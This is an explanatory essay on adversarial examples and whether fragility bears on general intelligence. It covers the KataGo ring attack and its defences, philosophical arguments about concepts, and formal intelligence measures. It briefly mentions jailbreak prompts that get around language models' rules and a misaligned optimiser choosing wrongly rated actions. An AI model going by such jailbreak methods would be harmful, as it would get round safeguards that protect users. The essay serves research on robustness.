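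The adversary loses even to amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by becoming a stronger player. One member of the research team, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

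Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat a superhuman program. People have also used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

### Three defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a later version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

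Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence on later versions and tried two more. One was repeated adversarial training, in which they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which compares all parts of the board with each other, in case the convolutional design was the cause. For every defence, they trained new adversaries:

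| Defended program | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

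The 91% comes from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other five adversaries in the table all used some form of the ring. The vision transformer, which at 32,768 visits plays at about the level of the best humans, also lost to them, so the convolutional design can't be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the ring.

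After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust.

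The programs' failure to generalise is more striking. They saw many examples and learned to handle mostly those. The different rings look much the same to a person, and an amateur can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation.

### What Go can show about classifiers

The KataGo results refute the simplest version of the hypothesis, that very high average performance is enough for robustness. They also avoid two problems with image experiments. A game has a definite winner, so Fort's objection about altered pictures, that the attack changed the correct answer, doesn't apply. And the best possible player would be both strong and unexploitable, so the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for some classification tasks can't explain the losses.

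The Go attack is much less informative about why classifiers fail. The adversary steers the game towards positions that would hardly ever arise in KataGo's self-play, which is closer to an extreme change in the data than to a perturbation of eight brightness steps. Its games look bizarre to anyone who knows Go, whereas a perturbed photograph looks ordinary to a person. The ring is also a visible pattern that KataGo has not learned to handle, while many adversarial perturbations reverse faint patterns that a network has learned too well.

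KataGo is also a narrow system that only plays Go, while the hypothesis concerns systems that are general as well as capable. A more general system might detect that its opponent was playing strangely, or change its strategy after repeatedly losing the same way. The KataGo networks in these tests were fixed, so they couldn't learn from their losses as a human player would. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while someone is trying to exploit it.

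### Scale with and without robust training

Larger models are not reliably more robust without adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that more pre-training alone has brought limited improvement, if any. They cite Howe et al., who found that larger language models tend to be slightly more robust on most tasks, but not consistently. They also cite Ren et al., who found that language models with more pre-training were less robust on tests of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

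Scale has a much clearer effect when the training includes attacks. Zaremba and colleagues cite AdvXL, a 2024 project that applied adversarial training to a network with about one billion parameters, using about five billion examples. On ImageNet, it reached 71% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work, and 83.9% clean accuracy. With ordinary training, even large networks have robust accuracy close to zero.

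Capability and robustness are therefore partly separate. More capable systems can gain more from robust training, and longer reasoning can make some attacks less successful even without such training. But high robustness to an attacker who optimises against the system has so far appeared only where designers trained or built for it, and the Go results show that even these defences can fail against new attacks. Capability alone may sometimes help. The small GPT-5 models resisted a transferred attack better than their predecessors, but it isn't known whether their designers had trained them for that.

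FAR.AI left open the possibility that systems both general and as competent as people will be naturally robust, even if neither property is enough by itself. Results from KataGo can't settle this because it isn't general. When a transferred attack on a commercial model fails, the model may be more resistant, or it may be a poor match for the networks used to make the attack. The companies that build these models could test the possibility more directly by running the same white-box attack, adapted to each model, on successive generations at a fixed budget, and comparing models trained against attacks with those that weren't.

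## Whether fragility shows a lack of understanding

If faint changes to a picture still fool very capable systems, perhaps those systems never understood what the picture shows. For a classifier that recognises pandas, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever has the concept of a panda and applies it correctly to one picture also applies it correctly to every picture that differs from it only trivially.
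2. Classifiers label a picture of a panda correctly but mislabel some pictures that differ from it only trivially.
3. Therefore, classifiers lack the concept of a panda.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Both premises depend on the word "trivially", and the first also depends on "every".

### Where the argument comes from

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the argument its best-known image when they wrote that classifiers had built a "Potemkin village", a sham front that looks solid only from the usual viewpoint. They were commenting on Szegedy and colleagues' results, which they thought "suggest" that classifiers do not learn the concepts behind the labels. At the end of their own paper, they made a weaker claim, that correct answers on test data do not imply that a model truly understands its task. This claim is much easier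 to defend than the Potemkin remark, in which they treated fragility as evidence that understanding is missing.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls it "somewhat misguided" to criticise deep networks for being vulnerable. A network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that stays constant around each training picture and still gives different pictures different labels, which a linear classifier can't do. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. The paper attributes the vulnerability mainly to the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train, and acknowledges that one might conclude such models are intrinsically flawed.

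*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to language models. It reports that they can answer the key questions about a concept correctly without comprehending it, and concludes that researchers should re-examine widely trusted benchmarks. Test questions are useful for people because those who answer correctly have usually understood the concept. The same may not be true of machines, which can fail in ways that no student does.

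Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that a system trained to play the video game Breakout lacked concepts that people credited it with. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a widely shared video, a system built by the AI company DeepMind "realizes" after 240 minutes of training that digging a tunnel through the wall works best. Marcus replied that the system doesn't understand what a wall or a tunnel is. He cited an experiment in which a newer system of the same kind failed when researchers changed the paddle's height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. He called crediting such a system with the concept of a wall an "overattribution", a term from animal psychology.

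He discusses fooled image classifiers separately in his paper, as a reason not to trust deep learning's answers fully. His examples include yellow and black stripes that a network labelled a school bus, and a 3D-printed turtle that another network labelled a rifle. He concludes from these cases only that such systems do well on much of a task but are easy to fool.

He did trace both problems to the same cause: networks work close to their training data and fail further out. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They copied some new even numbers correctly but turned 15 into 14. An even number always ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to copy a 1 in the last place.

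Anyone who understood that the task was copying would have got 15 right, so this failure is good evidence that the networks had learned something else. The misclassification of a perturbed panda is harder to interpret. Photographs practically never contain the attacker's pattern, so the image is outside the training data in that sense, but it is also extremely close to an ordinary photograph. And if Ilyas and colleagues are right that many attacks reverse patterns that predict the label on new pictures, poor generalisation can't be the whole explanation.

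### Knowing something and failing to show it

People who have a concept sometimes misapply it. Native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", although they know the correct form. Linguists therefore distinguish competence (what someone knows) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that comparisons of people with machines need the same distinction.

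Psychologists check whether a failure shows a lack of competence by removing a possible obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they did know about falling, and their clumsy hands had hidden it. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim because his vocal tract was unsuited to speaking English. He still learned few words and never acquired the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the competence for language.

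Firestone gives several cases in which a similar correction changed the verdict on machines. For example, people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a picture drops abruptly once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, and researchers inferred that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the patches to suit people. When another group chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped abruptly too.

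Another of Firestone's cases supports less than he claims. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After training on pictures in which only the shape indicated the class, networks classified such pictures as cats. Firestone concludes that networks could classify by shape, but their usual training had never required it. However, the new training changed the networks' weights. An English speaker who learns Mandarin from lessons had the ability to learn it, but didn't know it beforehand. The experiment likewise shows that networks of this design can learn to classify by shape, but it doesn't show that the ordinary ones already could.

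Kim et al., whose work Firestone describes, trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one version of the task, people need about six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. Neither poor eyesight nor a limited list of answers can explain this failure, so Firestone accepts it as a real gap in what those networks could do.

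Adversarial examples are also hard to dismiss as errors of performance rather than understanding. Elsayed and colleagues found perturbations that fooled networks even behind a layer that blurred each picture as the retina does, while people's errors rose by only a few percentage points. This suggests that the networks' errors don't depend only on fine detail that the eye never passes on. Limited time to think doesn't seem to fully explain the errors either. A classifier gets a single look, whereas a person can look again and think, but when Nie and colleagues gave multimodal models more time to reason, it didn't consistently protect them against altered pictures.

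A network's earlier layers often still indicate the right class after an attack has changed the final answer, which is the best evidence that the network has competence its output doesn't show. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, which used those layers, lost most of its accuracy once testers attacked it properly. The earlier layers had been right only because the attacks hadn't targeted them.

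Firestone's distinction is a stronger objection to the word "every" in the first premise. If having the concept of a panda means labelling every slightly altered picture correctly, people might not have it either, since nobody has been able to test a person with a gradient-based attack. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Ordinary networks have the concept if it requires labelling only nearly every altered picture correctly, because random changes of the same size as adversarial ones hardly affect them.

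The argument needs a standard between these two, under which someone who has the concept must apply it correctly despite even the changes that a determined search can find. People may well meet this standard when the changes are very small. That is a prediction about an experiment nobody has carried out, but it appears in the first premise as part of what it means to have a concept.

### Whether the changes are trivial

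Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their own perturbation was trivial because it isn't rational for a classifier to respond to a change smaller than the precision of its input. Saving the picture erases such a change, so it can't carry information about the animal photographed.

This applies to the panda that GoogLeNet called a gibbon, but not to the usual limit of eight brightness steps per pixel, which is well above the precision of the file. A change of that size can reverse a faint pattern that helps to tell cats from dogs. A network that changes its answer in that case is responding consistently to something in the picture, even though the change seems trivial to people.

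Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, draws a comparison with colour vision. Many animals and a few people have four kinds of colour receptor instead of three. Plumage that looks dull to most of us may be vivid to such an animal, and may matter a great deal in a mating display. The colours most of us miss are real properties of the feathers, so a bird that reacted differently when only those colours changed would not be confused.

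The comparison counters the claim that the network's responses are arbitrary, but the label is still wrong. The network's task was to name the animal, and the photograph still shows a panda, even though the attacker has added a gibbon-like pattern. Suppose a birdwatcher who recognises nightingales by their song hears a recording played from a bush and says "nightingale". He is wrong because he relied on one kind of evidence, but nobody would infer that he has no concept of a nightingale. He would, however, withdraw the label if he found a loudspeaker, whereas an ordinary classifier answers "gibbon" even with the panda's whole body in view.

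The reply also applies to only some attacks. Nakkiran's perturbations fool one network but rarely fool another, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learns nothing about real pictures. There is no sign that these perturbations contain a pattern people miss, so the second premise still holds for them.

### Patterns that the network itself creates

Researchers have mostly treated the patterns behind adversarial examples as either real properties of the data or meaningless noise. Buckner suggests that at least some may instead be artefacts, by which he means systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

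His simplest example is the Doppler effect. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener might wrongly think the horn itself has changed, but someone who knows the cause can use the drop to work out the train's speed. Weather forecasters use the same effect.

The Gibbs phenomenon is a closer parallel to machine learning. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps between two values, but any finite sum overshoots just after each jump. For a signal that alternates between −1 and 1, the sum of the first five waves peaks at 1.18, a twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125 waves, the peak is still 1.18, but it comes a five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump.

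The overshoot is a very reliable sign of where a jump is, but a misleading measure of the signal's height. In Buckner's hypothetical example of a heartbeat recording, the overshoot might help a doctor separate the phases of the beat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious error. Whether an artefact is a fault therefore depends on what it is used for.

Early image generators left an artefact in their pictures, a faint checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced it to a step that enlarges the image, and largely removed it by replacing that step. Buckner also speculates that networks that predict how proteins fold may depend for their success on patterns spread along the whole protein that nobody can grasp intuitively. Biologists could rely on such patterns more safely if they knew whether the patterns were artefacts and, if so, how they arose.

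To tell artefacts from real patterns, Buckner proposes finding out which designs and settings produce which kinds of feature. A pattern that appears only with one design, like the checkerboard, is probably an artefact. He also recommends triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully reliable. They study the same question with several very different methods and trust a result that all of them produce.

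Perturbations made for one network often fool networks of other designs, which suggests that they aren't artefacts of a single design. This is weaker evidence against artefacts of deep learning in general, because all these networks learned by gradient descent from similar labelled pictures. People provide a far more independent test. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations of two steps slightly bias people's choices in the same direction, which suggests that the perturbations contain something real. However, Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features help only networks that learn from labels, which would suggest that the features are artefacts of the training method. The patterns are probably a mixture, but nobody has yet measured the proportions.

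Even if many of them do turn out to be artefacts, it wouldn't follow that classifiers lack concepts. The listener who thinks the horn changed its note has the concept of pitch, but he lacks a theory of his own hearing that would tell him when to distrust it. Ordinary classifiers have nothing comparable either.

### A mismatch with human concepts

A fragile network may have learned a category well, but not quite the one that people meant. Buckner connects this possibility with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every emerald examined fits "grue" just as well as "green", so the evidence alone can't explain why we expect emeralds to stay green. Goodman thought we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped our perception to favour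 categories that helped our ancestors survive.

Networks don't share that history. Suppose a category matches "panda" on all ordinary photographs but differs from it when a faint pattern is present. This category fits the training data as well as the human category does, so learning it isn't a mistake in reasoning from the data.

Salvatore and colleagues present the "exponential misalignment" of networks with people as a link between adversarial examples and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The two problems have a similar structure. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down the rule they use, so they convey it through labelled examples. The network learns a rule that agrees with theirs on most new photographs, but a search can find a slightly altered version of almost any photograph on which the two rules disagree.

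People can't write down their values either. An AI system that learned from examples which actions are good might judge nearly all ordinary actions correctly. But if it searched a huge range of possible actions for the one it rated highest, it could choose one it had rated wrongly. On this view, robust vision is a small, well-defined version of the alignment problem and a sensible place to try out solutions.

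However, adversarial training, the main remedy for vision, may not work for actions. It needs a list of allowed changes and a reason to believe that the right label stays the same under all of them. Researchers mostly have both for photographs with a limit of eight steps, but nobody has such a list for actions. Asking people to judge each strange case would be slow, and they make mistakes about these cases too.

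A mismatch between a system's concepts and ours can't explain all fragility. Such a mismatch can arise when training examples don't fully specify what we mean, but the rules of Go define winning exactly, and KataGo still lost to a strategy that amateurs can beat. It lost because it lacked skill at the game it was trained to play.

A network can be nearly always right without learning the simple rule that separates two classes. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, and one of these networks made no errors on ten million new points. Yet its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that in some directions passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. An inexact boundary was enough to classify the training points correctly, and the data contained no faint extra pattern that the network could have used instead of the rule.

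Some categories may have no rule that a robust classifier could learn. Whether a business plan will make money can depend on tiny details, so a small change to the plan may change the right answer. It would be unreasonable to demand robustness there. But this doesn't excuse errors on the altered panda image, which people still recognize as a panda.

### Evidence that would separate the diagnoses

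The argument's conclusion is that classifiers have no concept of a panda. They might instead have a different concept, or have the right one but apply it badly. These three possibilities lead to different predictions.

If a network had no concept at all, its errors under attack should follow no pattern that holds outside that network. This is true of the errors caused by Nakkiran's perturbations, but not of those caused by ordinary PGD perturbations, which transfer to other networks and can be used to train a new network to recognise real pictures.

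If a network has the right concept but applies it badly, changing the test conditions without changing the weights should restore its correct answers. Blurring the input, asking a different question or reading the answer from another layer might be enough. Such measures often work against attacks designed without them in mind, but attacks designed to defeat them have usually succeeded. If the network has a different concept, only new training should restore its correct answers, and its errors should be systematic and shared by networks with similar training.

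Evidence from robustly trained networks mostly supports the diagnosis that ordinary networks have learned a different concept. Robust networks can have the same design as ordinary ones and learn from the same photographs and labels, but they are also trained to keep their answer when an image changes slightly. PGD with a large L2 budget fools Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. The perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues computed on robust networks also changed what people saw. So the ordinary network's design can learn a category closer to the human one, but its training led it to learn a different one.

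A sceptic could reply that adversarial training only adds a long list of exceptions to a poor concept. If so, the network should be robust only to the kinds of change used in training, and to a considerable extent this is the case. Schott and colleagues fooled the same digit classifier with much smaller L2 changes by using other attacks. Recognisable perturbations don't prove that a network has a human-like concept, since attacks on some fragile defences also produce them. Salvatore and colleagues judge even the most robust networks to be far from human categories.

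In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, 72% of the altered pictures that fooled the best network still showed their original class. If the network's concepts were nearly the same as human ones, it should fail mainly on altered pictures that people also find hard to recognise, so its errors give a rough idea of how far its concepts still are from ours.

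## Whether a measure of general intelligence should count worst-case failures

Even if ordinary classifiers have a concept of a panda that differs slightly from the human one, anyone rating their intelligence still has to decide how much their errors under attack should count. The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence includes attackers but gives them almost no weight.

### A weighted sum over environments

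Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is nearly the working definition of general intelligence here. They then made it exact. An agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person, takes turns with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

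Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, where the total is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. They want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for following this principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their aim of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this argument for the weights.

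Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable, but Legg and Hutter can still rank some agents. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, because it gets some reward in almost every environment. A network that sorts small pictures into ten classes is also limited to one task, so its score would be very low even if nobody ever attacked it.

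The sum includes attackers as parts of environments. One environment shows the agent unaltered pictures and rewards correct labels, and another alters each picture first. The second environment's program must also contain the attack. If the attack adds 1,000 bits, the second environment's weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A white-box attacker takes far more bits, because the formula uses the same environments for every agent, and the attacker's program would therefore have to contain the weights of the network it is meant to fool. A black-box attacker that adapts to the agent's answers, as Square Attack does, needs only a short program, but even that is long enough to make the environment's weight negligible.

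This conclusion depends somewhat on the computer used to measure program length. Changing the computer changes K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But the formula allows a machine with a built-in instruction for attacking classifiers, which would give the two environments almost equal weight.

### Two classifiers and a changing share of attacks

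Two networks from RobustBench show how much the weights matter. Classifier A is the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Classifier B is a robust network from 2023, with 93.27% and 71.07%. If an attacker alters a share q of the pictures, their overall accuracies are

A: 94.78(1 − q)

B: 93.27(1 − q) + 71.07q

| Share of pictures under attack | A | B |
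|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.78% | 93.27% |
| 1% | 93.83% | 93.05% |
| 10% | 85.30% | 91.05% |
| 50% | 47.39% | 82.17% |

B does better once q exceeds 1.51/(1.51 + 71.07), or about 2.1%. The two networks are the same throughout the table, so the ranking reverses only because the share of attacks changes.

If these are the only two environments in Legg and Hutter's sum, B scores higher when the environment with the attacker has at least 1/47 of the other's weight. Five extra bits reduce the weight to 1/32 and six reduce it to 1/64, so the attack program would have to fit into five bits. No attack is that short, so A scores higher.

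The 2.1% threshold is unusually favourable to robust training because B is a much larger network than A and also trained on 50 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel found that robust networks lost an average of 7.59 points of clean accuracy compared with matched ordinary networks, and averaged 53.44% robust accuracy. If the ordinary network scores zero under attack, these averages give a threshold of 12.4%. For CIFAR-100 it is about 35%. The threshold also depends on how much harm errors do. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 2.1% threshold falls to 0.2%.

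A program that sorts holiday photographs may never be attacked, while people try every day to get past a filter for violent pictures. The right value of q therefore depends on where the classifier is used, and it seems odd for a classifier's intelligence to depend on that.

Multiplying the two accuracies and taking the square root avoids choosing q, but it is still a choice of how to weigh attacks, and an extreme one, because it makes robustness a condition for having any intelligence. B scores 81.4% under this rule. A scores zero, the same as a network that couldn't label any picture, though A is surely better than that.

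### Learning new skills and matching an educated adult

François Chollet's definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) puts less weight on performance. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. His ARC-AGI benchmarks test this with puzzles that people find easy but that should not be solvable by memorisation or brute force.

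In a passage quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), Chollet uses "robustness" to mean the lowest of several levels of generalisation, not resistance to attack. A system at this level can cope with "known unknowns" within one task or a fixed set of tasks. The next level is flexibility across related tasks, and above that is the generality of people. Perturbations within a published budget are arguably known unknowns within one task, so an ordinary classifier, which such perturbations can fool, falls short at the lowest level.

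On this definition, the amount of training needed to remove a weakness should matter more than the weakness itself. The CIFAR-10 record holder was trained on hundreds of millions of images and KataGo on many examples of the ring attack, yet both remained vulnerable, which suggests that they learn inefficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects, however, that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence, and a system could be good at such puzzles but still vulnerable to attack.

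*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-5 scored 57% overall.

Christian Szegedy, whose team introduced adversarial examples, and Matthias Hein, who co-designed AutoAttack, both helped to write this definition, yet none of its ten abilities involves resisting an attacker. The closest item is recognising objects in pictures, "including distorted images", but this tests whether a system can handle ordinary variation. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions, but this is to catch systems that have trained on the test.

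Adding attacks to the existing picture tests would make little difference to the total score. Visual perception, which includes captions and video as well as object recognition, contributes only four of the 100 points. An otherwise perfect system that failed every visual perception test under attack would still score 96.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a high total can hide a serious weakness. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory, and so would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total. The same reasoning would support an eleventh score for performance under attack. By their standard, the pass mark should be whatever an educated adult achieves, but nobody knows how well educated adults would do against attacks designed for people.

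### The effort needed to cause a failure

*The Hawk Effect*, a position paper for ICML 2026, proposes measuring robustness separately. The title refers to what happened to KataGo, where an agent with superhuman results collapsed against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The paper treats this as a structural risk for any deployed system of finite capacity that faces an adaptive attacker. It therefore gives machine intelligence at least two dimensions: domain-adjusted competence at standard tasks, and the work an adaptive attacker needs to make the system fail. The Adversarial Work Criterion is a first concrete version of the second.

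With two scores, nobody has to choose q before comparing systems. The current record holder beats B on both. A and B each win on one score, so which of them is better depends on what the classifier is for.

Measuring the work an attack takes also avoids a problem with scoring an agent by its worst environment. For any program that always responds the same way to the same history, an environment can contain a copy of the program, run it to predict the next action, and reward only a different action. Every such program therefore has a worst-case score of zero over all possible environments, however capable it is. An agent that chooses at random between two actions would get half of the reward. A useful measure has to limit the attacker, as a perturbation budget does, or include how much work the attack takes.

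Even when attacks succeed against every system, the amount of computation needed to find them is informative. New adversaries beat all the defended Go programs, but finding those adversaries took far more computation than the single gradient step that often defeats an ordinary image classifier.

The effort an attack takes is hard to define. Computation is easy to count, but Carlini broke one defence by changing a single character of code, and the hard part was knowing which character to change. If the score counted only computation, a defence that masks its gradients would look strong until someone thought of a better attack. The effort also falls after the first success, so the figure for the first attack would be very different from the figure for the hundredth. The first ring attack on KataGo took heavy computation, but a Go expert could then repeat it unaided.

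The measurement is even harder for general systems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that users can combine a general model's tasks in arbitrary ways, such as solving an equation through a poem in Latin, and that this makes a minimum level of performance orders of magnitude more difficult to guarantee. An attacker can search all these combinations for the failure that takes the least effort to cause. If the second score were the least effort needed across all tasks, a system could lose points by gaining an ability, because the new ability might be the easiest to attack. It would be fairer to compare the effort needed within the same domain.

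These are reasons to expect rough scores, but not to combine them into one total. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will keep lagging behind average capability. If it does, a single average would keep rising while hiding a persistent gap between the two.

### Strange intelligence and human blind spots

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that two dimensions are far too few to describe intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, so an agent can be strong on some and weak on others in countless combinations. Someone could list the kinds, weight them and calculate a single score, such as 3.56, but another list with equally plausible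 weights would give a very different number. A and B are a small example of this, with only two kinds of environment.

They expect AI systems to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman abilities and errors that few people would make, because these systems work so differently from brains. They compare this to convergent evolution. Several animal lineages evolved flight separately, and their wings don't all fail in the same conditions.

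Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that one absurd error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, can show that a network is nowhere near human intelligence only if intelligence is a single quantity. If intelligence has many dimensions, the error alone just reveals a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

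This is right about a single absurd error, but adversarial examples are a harder case because they lie close to almost every picture that an ordinary classifier labels correctly. A literal blind spot is a small region that one can avoid by looking elsewhere, whereas classifier A labels few pictures correctly that don't have an adversarial example nearby.

Random changes of the same size seldom cause these errors, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reply works well when nobody is searching for such errors, but much less well when an attacker is.

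Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn critics against relying on failure at "a single task or small range of tasks". It isn't clear that fragility is a failure of this kind. One could count naming pictures under attack as one task among thousands, or count each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories separately and find a failure in every one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no correct way to count tasks, so they can't assume the first count, which makes fragility look minor.

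But their main conclusion still holds despite this objection. A model that mislabels altered photographs may still prove theorems or write good programs, and its errors on photographs are very weak evidence about those abilities. Their definition can also include environments with attackers, because it makes generality relative to the environments one cares about. People achieve many of their goals among rivals, swindlers and negotiators. A system that fails whenever an opponent studies it is less capable in those environments than its ordinary scores suggest, and its intelligence is to that extent less general.

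### Weaknesses that a superintelligence might keep

It would be natural to expect a sufficiently intelligent system to have no obvious weaknesses, since it should notice any that people can see. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, disputes this. His Achilles heel hypothesis is that even a superintelligent system could have stable flaws in its reasoning that lead to plainly irrational choices when an adversary sets up the right situation. A flaw of this kind has four properties:

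- Designers or training can introduce it.
- It stays in the system over time.
- It causes failures in unusual situations.
- It does little or no harm in typical ones.

One of his examples concerns causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action that it expects to cause the best outcome. A very accurate predictor has the agent's source code and offers it two closed boxes. The predictor has put −$1 in the box that it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. If the agent thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, the expected value of each is (−1 + 3)/2 = $1. If it thinks one box is more likely to hold the $3, that box is worth more than $1. The agent therefore expects to gain at least $1 by playing, but it loses $1 whenever the predictor is right.

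In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a white-box attacker: it runs a copy of the agent and fills the boxes according to what the copy chooses. The agent's flaw would never appear in ordinary decisions, where nobody does this.

A very intelligent agent probably would not keep this flaw for long. After losing a hundred rounds in a row, any agent that learns from experience should doubt its calculation. Casper himself notes that in a related dilemma, an agent following causal decision theory would choose to rewrite its own code to stop following it. Stability is therefore the property that most needs support, but his survey of nine possible weaknesses gives theoretical examples rather than tests of real systems.

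Casper claims only that such flaws are possible, and says the hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build human-level systems that had them. KataGo's weakness is similar in that it hardly affects ordinary play and outlasted several defences. But it lies in how KataGo judges positions rather than in a theory of choice, and KataGo is not a general system. Pixel perturbations differ from both. These cases show that a system can succeed in typical situations and still fail in situations an opponent selects.

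### Necessary, sufficient or merely evidence

If general intelligence required robustness to every possible attack, no fixed, deterministic program could have it, and people probably could not either. Yampolskiy, who argues that people are not fully general, quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which someone cuts a person's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a fixed but random order. LeCun is certain that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if this happened in infancy. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn equally well from pictures scrambled this way.

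Legg and Hutter also argue that intelligence does not require success in every situation. In their example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent person will have worked out that "yes" is the best answer, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent person who hasn't seen the pattern might say "no" and live. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given the available evidence.

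The person who is shot had no evidence of the gun, so the failure to avoid it doesn't show a defect in using information. The altered picture, however, still contains enough evidence for anyone to recognize a panda. A classifier that mislabels it therefore has a real defect in using information, even if a general intelligence could have some defects of this sort.

A weaker requirement is more plausible. A system that opponents could defeat with little effort in most of what it does would not achieve a wide range of goals wherever it had opponents. This broad but limited robustness therefore does seem necessary for generality in a world with rivals. Resistance to image changes of eight brightness steps is only a small part of it, and a system that doesn't process images wouldn't need that part at all.

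Robustness is clearly not sufficient. Even the record holder, which is both accurate and robust, can only sort pictures into ten classes.

Fragility is some evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, but its strength depends on how common fragility would be among generally intelligent systems. Suppose that 95% of narrow systems and 80% of general ones would be fragile. These numbers are invented, but the first can't be far off for systems without special training. If someone began with a 50% probability that a system was general, finding it fragile would lower this only to 46%, while finding it robust would raise it to 80%.

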